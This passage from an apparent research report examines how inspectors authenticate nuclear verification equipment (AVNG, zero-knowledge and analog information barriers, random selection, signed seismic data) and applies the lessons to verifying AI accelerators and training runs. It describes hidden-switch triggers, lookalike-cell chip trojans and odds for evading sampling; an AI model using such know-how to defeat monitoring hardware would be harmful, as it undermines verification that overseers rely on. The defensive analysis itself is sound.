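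The initiative ended in September 2002. The working group's final report said the group had found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out inspections. Shea blames the end mainly on the new governments of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin, which were less interested in the project. He is probably right about the politics, but the report was too optimistic about the technology, because nobody had yet shown how the IAEA would authenticate a detector built by the state under inspection.

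### A detector with two modes

After the initiative ended, work continued on the hardware, a neutron and gamma-ray measurement system called the AVNG. According to Smith and MacArthur's *AVNG* (2019), all three parties took part in the initial design, the United States paid for the final system, and VNIIEF, the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, built it. The parties signed the contract on 30 November 2001, according to *AVNG System Objectives and Concept* by Razinkov, Livke and colleagues. The original plan was to develop an instrument for the storage facility at Mayak.

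American laboratories had already built two prototypes, and these revealed a conflict between secrecy and repair. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) reports that some intermittent faults appeared only when the information barrier was active, and that the barrier hid the diagnostic information that would have explained them. The paper suggests letting the host read error codes privately through a one-way link. That would help with repairs but would also give the host another private connection to equipment that the inspectors have to trust.

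The AVNG had an open mode and a secure mode. In open mode, an external screen showed the gamma-ray spectrum, the neutron results and the calculated values, so inspectors could check them against a sample of known composition. In secure mode, the operators removed the screen and only the coloured lights remained. Grooves cut into the outside of a container marked its contents as unclassified, and the system allowed open mode only when its sensors detected the grooves.

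Two modes are useful only if the measuring software cannot detect which one is in use, so the designers used two computers. The control computer received the signal from the container sensors, while the measurement computer collected and analysed the radiation data. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues) explains that no information could pass from the control computer to the measurement computer, which therefore carried out the same operations on every item.

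This design removes the most obvious trigger for a hidden switch, but the radiation might provide another. The reference samples were plutonium oxide made from reactor material, whereas the core of a bomb is metal. Oxygen in the oxide produces extra neutrons, so a rigged program might identify a reference sample from its neutron data. Langner and colleagues had warned in 2001 that the unclassified samples might be "quite unlike the inventory" that inspectors needed to verify. The control computer would need as much scrutiny, because it received both the mode signal and data from the measurement computer.

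Smith and MacArthur add that the AVNG relied more on software to control access to information than earlier American systems did. This gave the inspectors more code to examine. The Russian system also enclosed the equipment in a shielded room, whereas the American designs had used shielded boxes.

### Three days at Sarov

VNIIEF demonstrated the finished system to American visitors in June 2009. The detector and the plutonium were in a secure area, while the Americans stayed in a conference room in an open part of the site, with a telephone line to the operators. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, reports that the Russian operators took measurements each morning in front of a continuously running camera, and that the Americans watched the recording in the afternoon while Russian experts answered questions.

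The Americans needed evidence that the video was not an old recording. At the start of each day they gave the Russians an object that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and later looked for it in the video. They telephoned requests to "smile and wave at the camera" and noted the times. They also chose which plutonium sample the operators would measure next. These checks were good evidence that the recording was new and that the operators were following instructions, but they gave no information about the circuits inside the cabinet.

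The operators made seven measurements of test items, six of them in open mode, and the lights were correct every time. One measurement was of a decoy containing californium and europium, which gave off neutrons and gamma rays but held no plutonium. For the single secure measurement, the operators used a container holding one kilogram of plutonium with a ratio of 0.25, and filled in its grooves so that the system would treat it as classified. The lights correctly showed that plutonium was present, but that its ratio was too high and its mass was below the two-kilogram threshold.

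The secure measurement showed that the AVNG did not pass everything once the screen was gone, but it could not rule out a switch with a more specific trigger. The most demanding test of accuracy would have been a two-kilogram sample with a ratio of 0.10, exactly at both thresholds. The set included such a sample, but Kondratov and colleagues do not list it among the items measured.

On the last day, the operators opened a door during a secure measurement, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power. The system shut down as designed, which clears the measurement data from memory. Most of these trials therefore tested whether the system protected Russia's secrets, and they gave the Americans little reason to trust the indicator lights.

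The Americans arrived knowing the specifications, the design and the earlier test results, which helped them follow what they saw. But they could not independently confirm that the equipment in the secure area matched the drawings. Thron and colleagues mention random selection of components only as something the modular design could make easier. They conclude that authenticating such a system "will generally not produce an absolute level of confidence" and that confidence has to come from many separate measures.

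### What each check can find

American laboratories drew up a list of such measures in 2000 and 2001, largely with Mayak in mind. Each is effective against some attacks but nearly useless against others.

Tests with known radioactive sources can find accidental faults but not a hidden switch. A host could also supply a mislabelled source that makes an inaccurate detector look accurate, so Kouzes and Fuller want the monitoring party to measure the sources independently on another system. Langner and colleagues describe an electronic simulator that imitates the pulses from a radiation detector. Inspectors can use it to test the electronics over a wide range of values without the host's samples, but it bypasses the detector, so it cannot find faults there.

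Documents help inspectors find parts that should not be present. Geelhood and colleagues ask for circuit diagrams, parts lists, wiring diagrams, manufacturers' data sheets and the components' production lots. An extra chip on a board then has no matching entry in the documents, and the host has to explain it. But a host can supply accurate drawings of a legitimate device and install something different, or describe a malicious feature as an ordinary one. Documents are therefore mainly useful for comparison with the equipment.

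For software, this comparison can be exact. The host provides the source code, the compiler that translates it and the build instructions. The monitoring party builds its own copy and checks that it matches, bit for bit, both the program the host submitted and the one installed in the device. If the host has secretly added code to the installed program, the copies differ. The comparison does not catch a malicious instruction in the source code, or one that a rigged compiler adds to both copies.

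Inspectors also have to read the installed program without letting the device falsify the result. Geelhood and colleagues suggest a hash, like those an H100 computes for its firmware. The monitoring party enters a number it chooses, and the device calculates a hash from that number and the contents of its memory. Because the number is new each time, the device cannot return a hash its builder stored in advance. A device with room for two programs could still run the malicious one and calculate the hash from the clean one. This is a good reason to remove or disable all unused memory, as another of their rules requires.

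Hardware inspection catches added boards, substituted components and altered wiring, but it works poorly inside modern chips. Kouzes and Fuller want inspectors to photograph the equipment down to individual circuit boards, because comparing photographs with a duplicate at home is more reliable than comparing two devices by eye. The monitoring party can also use the duplicate to trace signals and make measurements that would take too long during a visit.

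One way around that difficulty is to buy the chip from a supplier who does not know what it is for. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) calls this a "blind buy". Tolk presented the idea to a Norwegian study group on disarmament in the year the work with Britain began. The buyer purchases processors, memory chips and compilers anonymously, ideally getting enough of the important parts from a single production lot to last the whole inspection programme. An adversary who wants to tamper with the inspection equipment then cannot tell which parts to alter.

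A blind buy protects against an attack aimed at a particular customer, but not against a back door that the manufacturer has put in every chip. It also requires a mass market. Kouzes and colleagues recommend it for commercial software with many buyers, but a custom-made part has only one buyer. A government that wanted thousands of advanced AI accelerators would struggle to buy them unnoticed.

All these checks show only the equipment's condition when it was checked. Seals and cameras are supposed to reveal any tampering afterwards. If a seal closes the cabinet and a camera is trained on the seal, an intruder has to defeat both at the same time. But a seal does not help if the device was already compromised when it was sealed. Tolk says the best seals should go on systems that inspectors are not allowed to examine after a secret measurement, because they will have no later chance to find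 a mistake.

Even legitimate repairs break the seal. By authenticating the device again afterwards, inspectors catch a host that used the repair to install a malicious part, but they don't catch anything the original examination missed unless they use a better method the second time. Kouzes and Fuller extend the rule to equipment in storage, including spare parts and radioactive sources. If inspectors cannot show that a spare has stayed under seal, they have to check it again before it goes into the device. Equipment in continuous use is harder to recheck, because inspectors must do so without interrupting its work.

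Kouzes and Fuller regard random selection, which the 1990 test protocol applied to CORRTEX recorders, as perhaps the most powerful method on the list.

The laboratories did not expect a party to use every method to its limit. Kouzes and Fuller describe a scale of authentication from 0 to 4. Level 3 is their preferred standard for monitoring equipment, and level 4 is the highest they consider economically possible. Kouzes and colleagues note that the cost of authentication rises faster than the confidence it provides, which never reaches 100 per cent. Although both parties must be able to examine the device, they also advise the monitoring party to keep some of its methods for checking it secret, since a host that does not know all the checks is less likely to risk cheating.

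### Designing for examination

The effort these checks take depends mostly on decisions made before anyone builds the device. If a host saves a few weeks by using software whose source code is unavailable, the inspectors may have to reconstruct that code from the finished program. Under the guidelines, designers should therefore accept a slower or less convenient instrument if it is easier to examine.

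The device should be simple and do only what the measurement requires. Kouzes and Fuller suggest that an old processor may be better than a new one with many unnecessary features. Geelhood and colleagues go into more detail:

- Designers should avoid an operating system such as Windows, in which corruption would be "essentially undetectable", and write a program that starts directly on the processor.
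- They should ground the lines of unused ports, because a port could carry the signal that triggers a hidden switch.
- They should use printed circuit boards, since inspectors would have to trace the wires of a hand-wired board one at a time.
- They should put the program in memory that nobody can rewrite, and run it from there.
- They should leave out code that the program never uses and code that can modify itself.

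Ordinary inputs could trigger a hidden switch. An operator could hold down a button for a certain time or wait a certain interval between two presses. A host could choose a canister's bar code number or weight to act as the trigger. Designers therefore have to remove the radio and the network connection and also limit every input that the host controls.

Modular construction makes these checks manageable. The AVNG's custom electronics used standard commercial modules, each with one clearly defined function, and each of its software routines did one job. An inspector can learn what a module should do, compare it with another of the same type and replace it without disturbing the rest. The connections between modules still need checking because, as Kouzes and colleagues warn, parts that work correctly alone may not work correctly together.

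The documentation and source code must be complete for both parties' contributions, in line with the Los Alamos rule against black boxes.

These rules conflict when designers choose components. Commercial parts are cheap and suitable for blind buys, but they usually do far more than a detector needs. Custom parts can be very simple, but they have to be made to order, by a manufacturer that knows who the customer is. A later system from the American laboratories used commercial equipment wherever possible, which made it easier to build but harder to authenticate, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*.

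### A processor from the 1970s

Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University needed a processor that was both simple and commercially available, so they chose an old one. In 2019 they described a radiation detector built around the 6502, which went on sale in 1975 and was later used in the Apple II home computer. The 6502 has about 3,500 transistors, which are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope, while Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 80 billion.

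An inspector can therefore compare the layout of a 6502 with a known design, which is impractical for a modern processor. The chip's makers in the 1970s also had no reason to add a feature that would falsify the result, because they could not have known it would be used to inspect nuclear warheads more than 40 years later. Collectors and dealers worldwide still have examples, so each party can find its own.

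This argument applies only to genuine old chips. A state could manufacture a new chip with a hidden function and print an old date on it, so inspectors would still have to open some samples. They would also need to check the other parts of the detector, including the new software for the measurement and the connection between modern radiation sensors and a computer that was never designed for them.

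Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that old computers reduce the problem without eliminating it, because the parties still have to authenticate a stored program. They also write that every digital platform contains parts smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. That seems overstated for the 6502, whose circuit lines are several times wider, but their point about software is sound.

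### Keeping the secret out of the measurement

The experts of the Trilateral Initiative looked for a measurement that could not reveal a secret, but did not find one. In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed one based on the zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography that lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their proposal, the statement is that two objects are identical.

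The inspectors first need a reference warhead they have good reason to believe is genuine, for example one taken from a deployed missile they chose at random. A beam of neutrons then passes through the warhead to an array of detectors. A detector behind a dense part receives few neutrons, so the raw pattern would reveal the design. To prevent this, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count before the measurement.

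Suppose that N neutrons would reach a detector with nothing in the way, and that T of them get through the genuine warhead. The host gives that detector a starting count of N − T. After the measurement, its total is:

(N − T) + T = N

Every detector therefore shows the same total, apart from random variation. If N is 5,000, a detector that receives 1,000 neutrons starts at 4,000, and one that receives 3,000 starts at 2,000. Both finish at 5,000. If the host substitutes a fake that lets 1,500 neutrons through to the first detector, its total rises to 5,500 and the inspectors see the difference.

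The host could try to prepare starting counts that make a fake look correct. So the host has to prepare more than one set of detectors, and the inspectors choose which set to use with the reference warhead and which to use with the item they are checking. A set prepared for the fake would give the wrong answer if the inspectors used it with the genuine warhead. Princeton researchers later tested the method on arrangements of metal cubes.

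Inspectors can examine zero-knowledge detectors after the measurement and read the final counts directly, because those counts contain no secret if the host is honest. With an information barrier, inspectors cannot open the part that handled the secret spectrum once the measurement is done. The host of a zero-knowledge measurement instead has to protect the starting counts beforehand, because anyone who read them then could work out the design.

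Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology use a different kind of mask. They place a metal foil of secret composition in the neutron beam, together with the warhead. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies, called resonances. In simplified form, the fraction r that gets through at a resonance is:

r = e^(−σ(x + f))

Here x is the amount of uranium-235 in the warhead along the beam, f is the amount in the foil, and σ measures how strongly the isotope absorbs neutrons of that energy. The inspectors learn the sum of x and f but cannot separate them. If they measure the reference warhead and the candidate with the same foil, equal readings indicate equal amounts of uranium-235. Unequal readings would reveal the size of the difference, so the foil protects an honest host's secrets better than a dishonest host's.

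Kowitt and colleagues combined this foil with an information barrier that contains no digital logic or software. Slower neutrons reach the detector later, so the circuit can select an energy by counting only the neutrons that arrive within a set interval. In a test at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one interval covered a uranium-235 resonance and another covered energies at which neither uranium isotope absorbs strongly. The inspectors would see only the two counts, displayed in binary by a row of lights.

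The researchers used a sheet of highly enriched uranium in place of a genuine warhead and a plate of depleted uranium as the fake. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for the enriched uranium, with an uncertainty of 0.008, and 0.482 for the depleted uranium, with an uncertainty of 0.016. To compare them, they divided the difference by the combined uncertainty:

Z = (0.482 − 0.372) / √(0.008² + 0.016²) ≈ 6

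A difference this large would almost never occur by chance, so the circuit clearly distinguished the fake. But the test was fairly easy because the two materials were at opposite extremes of enrichment. The researchers had no plutonium to test and have not yet tested the circuit against a fake with the right materials in the wrong shape.

The circuit has about 500 components, each large enough for an inspector to test or X-ray separately, and only 15 of them handle the raw signal from the detector. Checking the circuit is a much smaller job than authenticating a processor and its software. But Kowitt and colleagues point out that somebody could still substitute a malicious component, and they have not worked out how to authenticate the detector, its power supply or the neutron generator. Before a measurement, the operators use a digital oscilloscope to set the time intervals. They then disconnect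 it, but the parties would have to be sure it had shown the right settings.

Chinese researchers have taken an interest in these methods. Kowitt and colleagues cite a 2025 study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines them with deep learning and a zero-knowledge protocol. A neural network seems to bring back much of the complexity that the analog circuit removes, though it might handle more complicated measurements.

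The analog design is easier to trust partly because nobody can reprogram it. To measure a different resonance, the operators have to adjust or rebuild the circuit by hand. That limitation is reasonable for an instrument with one task, but people buy AI accelerators because they can reprogram them for many different tasks.

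## Random selection and what it can detect

Once a device has measured a secret item, the monitoring party cannot take that device apart. Random selection lets the monitoring party take apart a different copy instead. The parties start with several supposedly identical devices. A party that wants to cheat must decide which copies to alter before chance or the other party's free choice determines which one is used and which one is examined.

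### The Los Alamos procedure

The six-step procedure that MacArthur and colleagues proposed in 2012 applies this idea to secret measurements:

1. The two parties develop the measuring system together, and each keeps an identical reference copy.
2. The host certifies several copies, checking that none of them can leak a secret.
3. The monitoring party randomly chooses one copy for the measurement and at least one other to take home. Both parties seal any remaining copies and store them as spares.
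4. The monitoring party examines its copy in its own laboratory, where it can take it apart.
5. The parties test the working copy together at the host's site.
6. They use it to measure the secret item.

The host still has the last private access to the working copy, as it does whenever a device measures something classified. But the monitoring party chooses the working copy only after the host has finished certifying all the copies, so any copy the host altered might end up in a foreign laboratory. The monitoring party never handles the working copy alone, so it has no opportunity to add a transmitter.

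Both parties then have to guard the equipment. The host watches the working copy from certification until the inspection, because a visitor left alone with it could undo the certification. The monitoring party watches the same copy once it is chosen. It also has to guard the copy it takes home, because if an altered copy is chosen for teardown, the host would want to swap it for a clean one on the way.

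The idea predates 2012. In 2010, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warned against treating random selection as a panacea in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*. Choosing a copy lets the monitoring party examine it in its own laboratory instead of during a short visit to the host's site. With enough time, the monitoring party can reverse-engineer that copy completely, but the selection itself does not authenticate anything. In exchange, the monitoring party has to be sure that the two copies stay identical.

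The joint test in step 5 adds less than the teardown, because a host that knows a test is under way can leave a hidden switch off. A realistic test needs several kilograms of plutonium or uranium, which belong to the host and have to stay in its facility. According to the 2012 paper, it is hard to imagine how inspectors could put a trusted sample into the machine without the host knowing which sample it was.

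### Which side chooses

Under the 1990 protocol for nuclear tests, the host chose at random between two sets of CORRTEX recorders, because the monitoring party had built them and the host feared spying. In the Los Alamos procedure, the monitoring party chooses instead, because the host has had the copies to itself and the monitoring party fears false readings. In both cases, the party that had no chance to alter the equipment makes the choice.

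| | 1990 test protocol | Los Alamos procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Who could have altered the copies unseen | The monitoring party, which built them | The host, which certified them in private |
| What the other party fears | Spying | False readings |
| Who chooses and examines a copy | The host | The monitoring party |
| Who can examine the working copy after use | The host, for up to 30 days | Only the host |

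Baker and colleagues suggest that the owner of an AI data centre could inspect a random sample of the monitoring party's measuring devices for unauthorised functions. As under the 1990 rule, the monitored party would be checking the monitoring party's equipment. For American-designed accelerators in a Chinese data centre, both countries might need to select chips to examine, China before installation and the United States afterwards.

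New START, the American–Russian nuclear treaty signed in 2010, gave the host more access to the working equipment. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the treaty's rules for equipment that inspectors supplied. The inspectors sent the equipment, or copies of it, 30 days before an inspection. The host could spend eight hours partly dismantling the equipment the inspectors would use, with an inspector present. The host also stored the equipment between inspections. This was tolerable because the detectors only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Vavrek and colleagues expect direct measurements of warheads to require much stricter authentication.

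### The odds with a few copies

Suppose a builder delivers two sets of equipment and has altered one of them. The other party picks one set at random to use and takes the other apart, so the altered set has a 50% chance of going into use unexamined. Altering both sets would be worse for the builder, because the other party would then be certain to take an altered one apart.

With a large stock of copies, let p be the fraction that the cheating party has altered. The other party chooses one copy for use and tears down n others. The cheat succeeds only if the copy in use is altered and all n of the others are clean:

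P(success) = p(1 − p)ⁿ

If the cheating party alters more copies, an altered one is more likely to go into use, but the examiners are also more likely to find one in the teardown. The cheating party's best choice is p = 1/(n + 1), found by setting the derivative to zero. The table shows the results if the examiners recognise every altered copy they open.

| Copies torn down | Best fraction to alter | Cheat succeeds | Teardown finds an altered copy |
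|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 10.5% | 58% |
| 9 | 10% | 3.9% | 61% |

In the remaining cases every chosen copy is clean, so the cheating party gains nothing and nobody catches it.

The 25 per cent figure for one teardown is lower than the 50 per cent for two sets because the stock is larger. With only two sets, if the altered one goes into use, the other is certain to be clean. With four copies and one teardown, the cheating party does best to alter two, which succeeds a third of the time, so extra copies help a little even if nobody opens them.

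These odds are for a single inspection. A patient government could do better over a long series of inspections by altering only one copy in a thousand. Most inspections would involve only clean copies. When an altered copy did come up, it would be equally likely to be any of the n + 1 copies chosen that day. The government would have nearly a 50 per cent chance of succeeding before being caught if the other party tore down one copy each time, and nearly 10 per cent if it tore down nine. But the government could not choose which inspection to corrupt, so this strategy would be of little use for getting a particular decoy past the inspectors.

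Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, work out the odds for a small batch. In their version the inspectors supply n copies of the instruments, the host examines n − 2 of them, and the parties use the last two interchangeably. The chance that two altered copies both escape examination is:

P(both escape) = 2 / [n(n − 1)]

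For ten copies this is about 2 per cent. But the formula applies only if the inspectors need both of the remaining copies to be altered. If one were enough for spying, they could alter a single copy, which would escape detection with probability 2/n, or 20 per cent.

All these formulas apply only if the cheating party cannot predict which items inspectors will choose. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that random sampling stops states from cheating with items they know inspectors will not check. If inspectors always took the crate nearest the door, a host would put a clean copy in that crate.

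### From a few copies to millions of chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests extensively testing a small random sample of finished devices, for example one in every thousand. Testers would feed the devices unexpected inputs, check that they disable themselves when tampered with, and image the chips in detail to compare them with the agreed design.

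If the testers sample a fraction q of the devices and an attacker has altered k of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one altered device is:

P(at least one in the sample) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| Altered chips | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,995 | 95% |

A footnote in the flexHEG study gives this formula but wrongly calls it the probability that the sample contains none of the altered devices. That probability is (1 − q)ᵏ, or 37 per cent for 1,000 altered chips. The study concludes that testers would have a 63 per cent chance of catching such a batch, which is correct if they recognise every altered device they test.

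Random sampling works better the more altered chips an attacker needs. According to the study, an attacker would have to compromise a large number of chips to get around rules on AI development, but might need only one to steal a powerful model. Sampling is almost useless against that kind of theft, but it is very effective at catching large-scale tampering. An attacker with 10,000 altered chips would escape detection only about once in 22,000 attempts.

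If an attacker has altered a fixed percentage of the chips, the testers need roughly the same number of samples however many chips the factory makes. If 1 per cent of the chips are altered, testing 299 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip, whether the production run is a hundred thousand or ten million.

Testing one chip in a thousand could mean testing about 20,000 chips, since *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The flexHEG study therefore suggests reserving the most expensive steps, such as thorough imaging, for a random subset of the sample. But if the testers imaged only one sampled chip in ten, their chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered chips would fall from 63 to 9.5 per cent for any alteration that only imaging could reveal.

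The study also proposes giving each customer a random selection of devices, so that an attacker could not direct a bad batch to a chosen buyer. If 1,000 chips in a run of a million were altered, a buyer of 10,000 would receive about ten of them. Random selection would therefore protect the buyer against an attack that needs thousands of altered chips in one place, but not against one that needs a single chip.

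Spot checks on AI training follow similar mathematics. In an experiment reported in *SciCheck* (2026), checkers re-ran ten randomly chosen segments of a training run to see whether the developer had carried out the computation. If the developer had fabricated 30 per cent of the segments, the formula predicted that at most 3 per cent of such runs would pass, and between 2 and 4 per cent did. If it had fabricated 10 per cent, the predicted limit was 35 per cent, but the measured rates ranged from 31 to 49 per cent. For the type of network with the highest rate, 22 of 45 such runs passed, and in 21 of those the ten draws missed every fabricated segment.

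### What a teardown can miss

The figure of 63 per cent assumes that the testers recognise any altered chip they examine. If they recognise one only with probability r, the chance of catching the batch becomes:

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − qr)ᵏ

When r is one half, the chance of catching 1,000 altered chips falls from 63 to 39 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance requires about 5,990 altered chips. In the Los Alamos procedure, the cheating party's best chance of succeeding against three teardowns would double from 10.5 to 21 per cent.

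This formula assumes that misses are independent, as when the image of one chip is blurred. A systematic blind spot would limit detection however many chips the testers examine. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the imaging method cannot show this kind of alteration at all, the chance of detecting it cannot exceed 50 per cent.

Researchers have found blind spots of this kind in chip inspection. To compare a chip with its design, examiners grind or etch it down, photograph it with an electron microscope and check the images against the layout files. An abstract from the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2022) describes a contest between two teams that tested this method. One team made small changes to the layouts of four chips, built with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre technology, and the other searched for differences between the manufactured chips and the layouts.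 The abstract describes the results as grounds for optimism, but Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* quotes Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, as saying that they missed changes on the smallest chips.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the images to find out whether better microscopes would solve the problem. Chip designers build circuits from a library of small ready-made units called standard cells. Most cells were easy to tell apart, but some pairs that do opposite jobs looked the same. One such pair is an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. At 28 nanometres, five pairs had identical patterns of visible connections, and the detection method missed most swaps within these pairs. The researchers attribute the problem largely to the cell libraries,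 not to poor images.

They then showed that replacing two cells in the 28-nanometre design of a small processor made every program run with the highest privileges, so any program could bypass secure boot or read secret keys. The researchers altered only the design files and did not manufacture the chip, but they already had images of almost all the cells it would contain.

The result applies to one set of images. More sensitive microscopy might distinguish some of the pairs, but imaging a whole chip that way would be difficult and expensive. The study also covers only attackers who swap one standard cell for another, whereas a fully malicious factory could make subtler changes. Dorschel and colleagues recommend finding the lookalike pairs in advance and leaving them out of the design, which they expect to have little effect on the chip's size or speed. Two states designing a chip together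 could adopt that rule, but it cannot be applied to chips already in use. The H100 is also made on a process several generations newer than 28 nanometres.

### A flaw in every copy

Random selection relies on differences between copies. If every copy has the same flaw, it doesn't matter which one the monitoring party uses and which it takes home. The teardown is certain to open a flawed copy, but it exposes the flaw only if the examiners can recognise it. Examining more copies gives them more chances to notice the flaw, but doesn't help if their methods can't detect it.

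In the Los Alamos procedure, joint development is meant to prevent shared flaws, because both parties study the design before anyone builds it. Both parties can still approve the same mistake, as Britain and Norway did with their detector's algorithm.

The cheapest way to introduce a flaw into a chip is to put it in every copy. A factory prints a chip's circuits through a set of patterned plates called masks, so a change to the masks appears in every chip made with them. To alter only some chips, the factory needs additional masks. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) argues that a factory might accept this expense if the attack were valuable enough, for example if it interfered with military operations. In that case, examining a few chips would not show that the rest of the batch was unaltered.

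An attacker inside the factory can therefore alter a few chips and hope that the testers choose others, or alter every chip and hope that the testers cannot recognise the change. A larger sample helps only against the first strategy. The second does not depend on which chips are sampled, and lookalike cells make it more plausible. A chip's designer has an even better opportunity, because it can put the flaw in the design files. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that inspectors evaluate the chip's design for back doors as well as checking that a few randomly selected chips match it.

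### After the choice

At best, the teardown shows that the working copy was sound when the monitoring party chose it. In their slides, MacArthur and colleagues call the selection "the tip of the iceberg" because all the copies also have to be tracked. According to the 2010 paper, tracking is especially difficult when the working copy is a large machine in the host's facility, far from the border.

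A weak chain of custody can cancel out the benefit of many teardowns. Tearing down nine copies reduces the cheating party's best odds to 3.9 per cent. But if the host has a 10 per cent chance of swapping the working copy unnoticed, it will succeed at least 10 per cent of the time, however many copies the monitoring party examines. The British and Norwegian teams lost sight of a bag of randomly chosen seals during a short walk, so 10 per cent may not be too pessimistic.

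Vavrek and colleagues assume that a government can defeat most seals and locks without leaving a trace. They propose testing the working instrument before and after the host has had it. The inspectors first run it through a secret sequence of random settings, some of them abnormal, and record the results. Later they repeat the sequence and look for differences larger than random variation in the radiation would explain.

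The settings can include the instrument's clock, which matters because one of the attacks the team tried was triggered by the time. During the hours of a planned inspection, hidden code would count 10 per cent of the gamma rays twice, so that a host could remove 10 per cent of the nuclear material from a weapon without changing the total count. The method detected both kinds of attack that the team tried on a laboratory detector.

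This second test also has gaps. The host could restore the original software before returning the instrument, so the inspectors must either get it back immediately after the measurement or run the test beforehand. After a secret measurement, the host may refuse to return the instrument. Because the test compares the instrument with its earlier behaviour, it cannot find a flaw that was there from the start.

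Equipment can be altered after the random choice without anyone breaking a seal. A repair can leave the working copy different from the one the monitoring party took home, and a firmware update could change every accelerator in a data centre at once. Inspecting random samples of equipment already in use helps to detect such changes. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that inspectors regularly examine a new sample of a data centre's chips for tampering or for traces of a forbidden training run. In its example calculations, the target is a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days. The flexHEG study similarly calls for random inspections of registered chips, on the grounds that the first tamper-protected enclosures are unlikely to be perfect.

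### The cost of copies

Much of the expense of random selection for nuclear detectors comes from building machines that nobody will use. MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that random selection "carried to extremes, can be cumbersome and expensive". They write that its operational practicalities are "not well understood" and that the balance between cost and additional confidence needs more study.

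Choosing among modules instead of whole systems would reduce the cost. The 2010 paper describes a neutron detector made of six separate slabs, so the monitoring party could take one slab home and leave the rest of the machine. Choosing each module separately also makes some attacks harder. If an attack needs two altered modules to work together, and the host has altered one of two copies of each, both altered modules will go into use only a quarter of the time. But very small modules are harder to keep track of.

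The same paper argues that once the monitoring party can take a module home, its size matters more than its complexity. That is reasonable for a slab of plastic or a circuit board, but an accelerator that fits in a suitcase has tens of billions of transistors, and even a laboratory with unlimited time would struggle to check them all.

Random selection faces the opposite constraint with accelerators. Spare copies are easy to get because a factory already makes the chips in large numbers, but examinations are scarce because each one destroys a chip and takes expensive equipment and many hours of skilled work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a four-level scheme for auditing AI developers that includes destructive testing of hardware samples only at its highest level. The scheme's creators describe its highest levels of assurance as "not yet technically and organizationally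 feasible".

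## Signed data and the risk of hidden messages

Random selection and teardown can show that a seismometer was sound when it was installed. An unattended station may then send data for years from the host's territory, over a cable or radio link that the host can interfere with. The monitoring party therefore needs proof that nobody has altered the data, and the host needs to read everything the station sends to check that it contains only seismic data.

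Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, wrote a series of papers on how to satisfy both parties. He also discovered that digital signatures, which seemed to solve the problem, could carry hidden messages.

### From encryption to signatures

In the 1970s, proposals for a ban on all nuclear tests included burying American seismographs in Soviet soil. *The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design* (Adleman and Rivest, 1978) reports that engineers could apparently make the buried instruments tamperproof but worried about the transmissions. The Soviet Union could have tested a weapon while sending the Americans a recording of quiet ground.

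Encryption would prevent this. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives an example in which each message is a 48-bit number followed by 16 zeros. The device encrypts all 64 bits together with a secret key, and the monitoring party accepts a message only if it decrypts to something ending in 16 zeros. A forger without the key can only guess, and the chance that a guess succeeds is:

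2⁴⁸ / 2⁶⁴ = 1/65,536

The message also has to include the time, or the host could record a quiet day's transmissions and send them again later.

The host cannot read encrypted messages, so it would have to let a foreign device send unknown data out of the country. Under one proposed compromise, the United States would have handed over each month's key at the end of the month so that the Soviet Union could check the messages already sent. Adleman and Rivest report that a month's delay was apparently unacceptable and that more frequent handovers created other risks. Simmons explains that no system with a single key can avoid the delay, because anyone who can decrypt the messages can also encrypt false ones.

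A shared-key authentication code reduces the problem. The device sends its readings unencrypted and adds a short code calculated from the readings and a secret key. The monitoring party has the same key, so it can repeat the calculation and compare the results. The host can now read the data, but the code still looks like random bits, and the host cannot check the code without the key, which would also let it forge readings.

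Public-key cryptography removes this difficulty by using different keys for writing and reading. In the version Adleman and Rivest describe, the seismograph turns each message M into a coded message C, and anyone with the second key can reverse the step:

C = Mᵉ mod n
M = Cᵈ mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after division by n, a very large number. The United States would lock the key e inside the seismograph and give d and n to the Soviet Union. Soviet officials could then decode every message before it left, but they could not forge one because they could not calculate e. Modern digital signatures usually leave the readings unencrypted and attach the coded part separately, but they also let the recipient of the public key check messages without being able to forge them.

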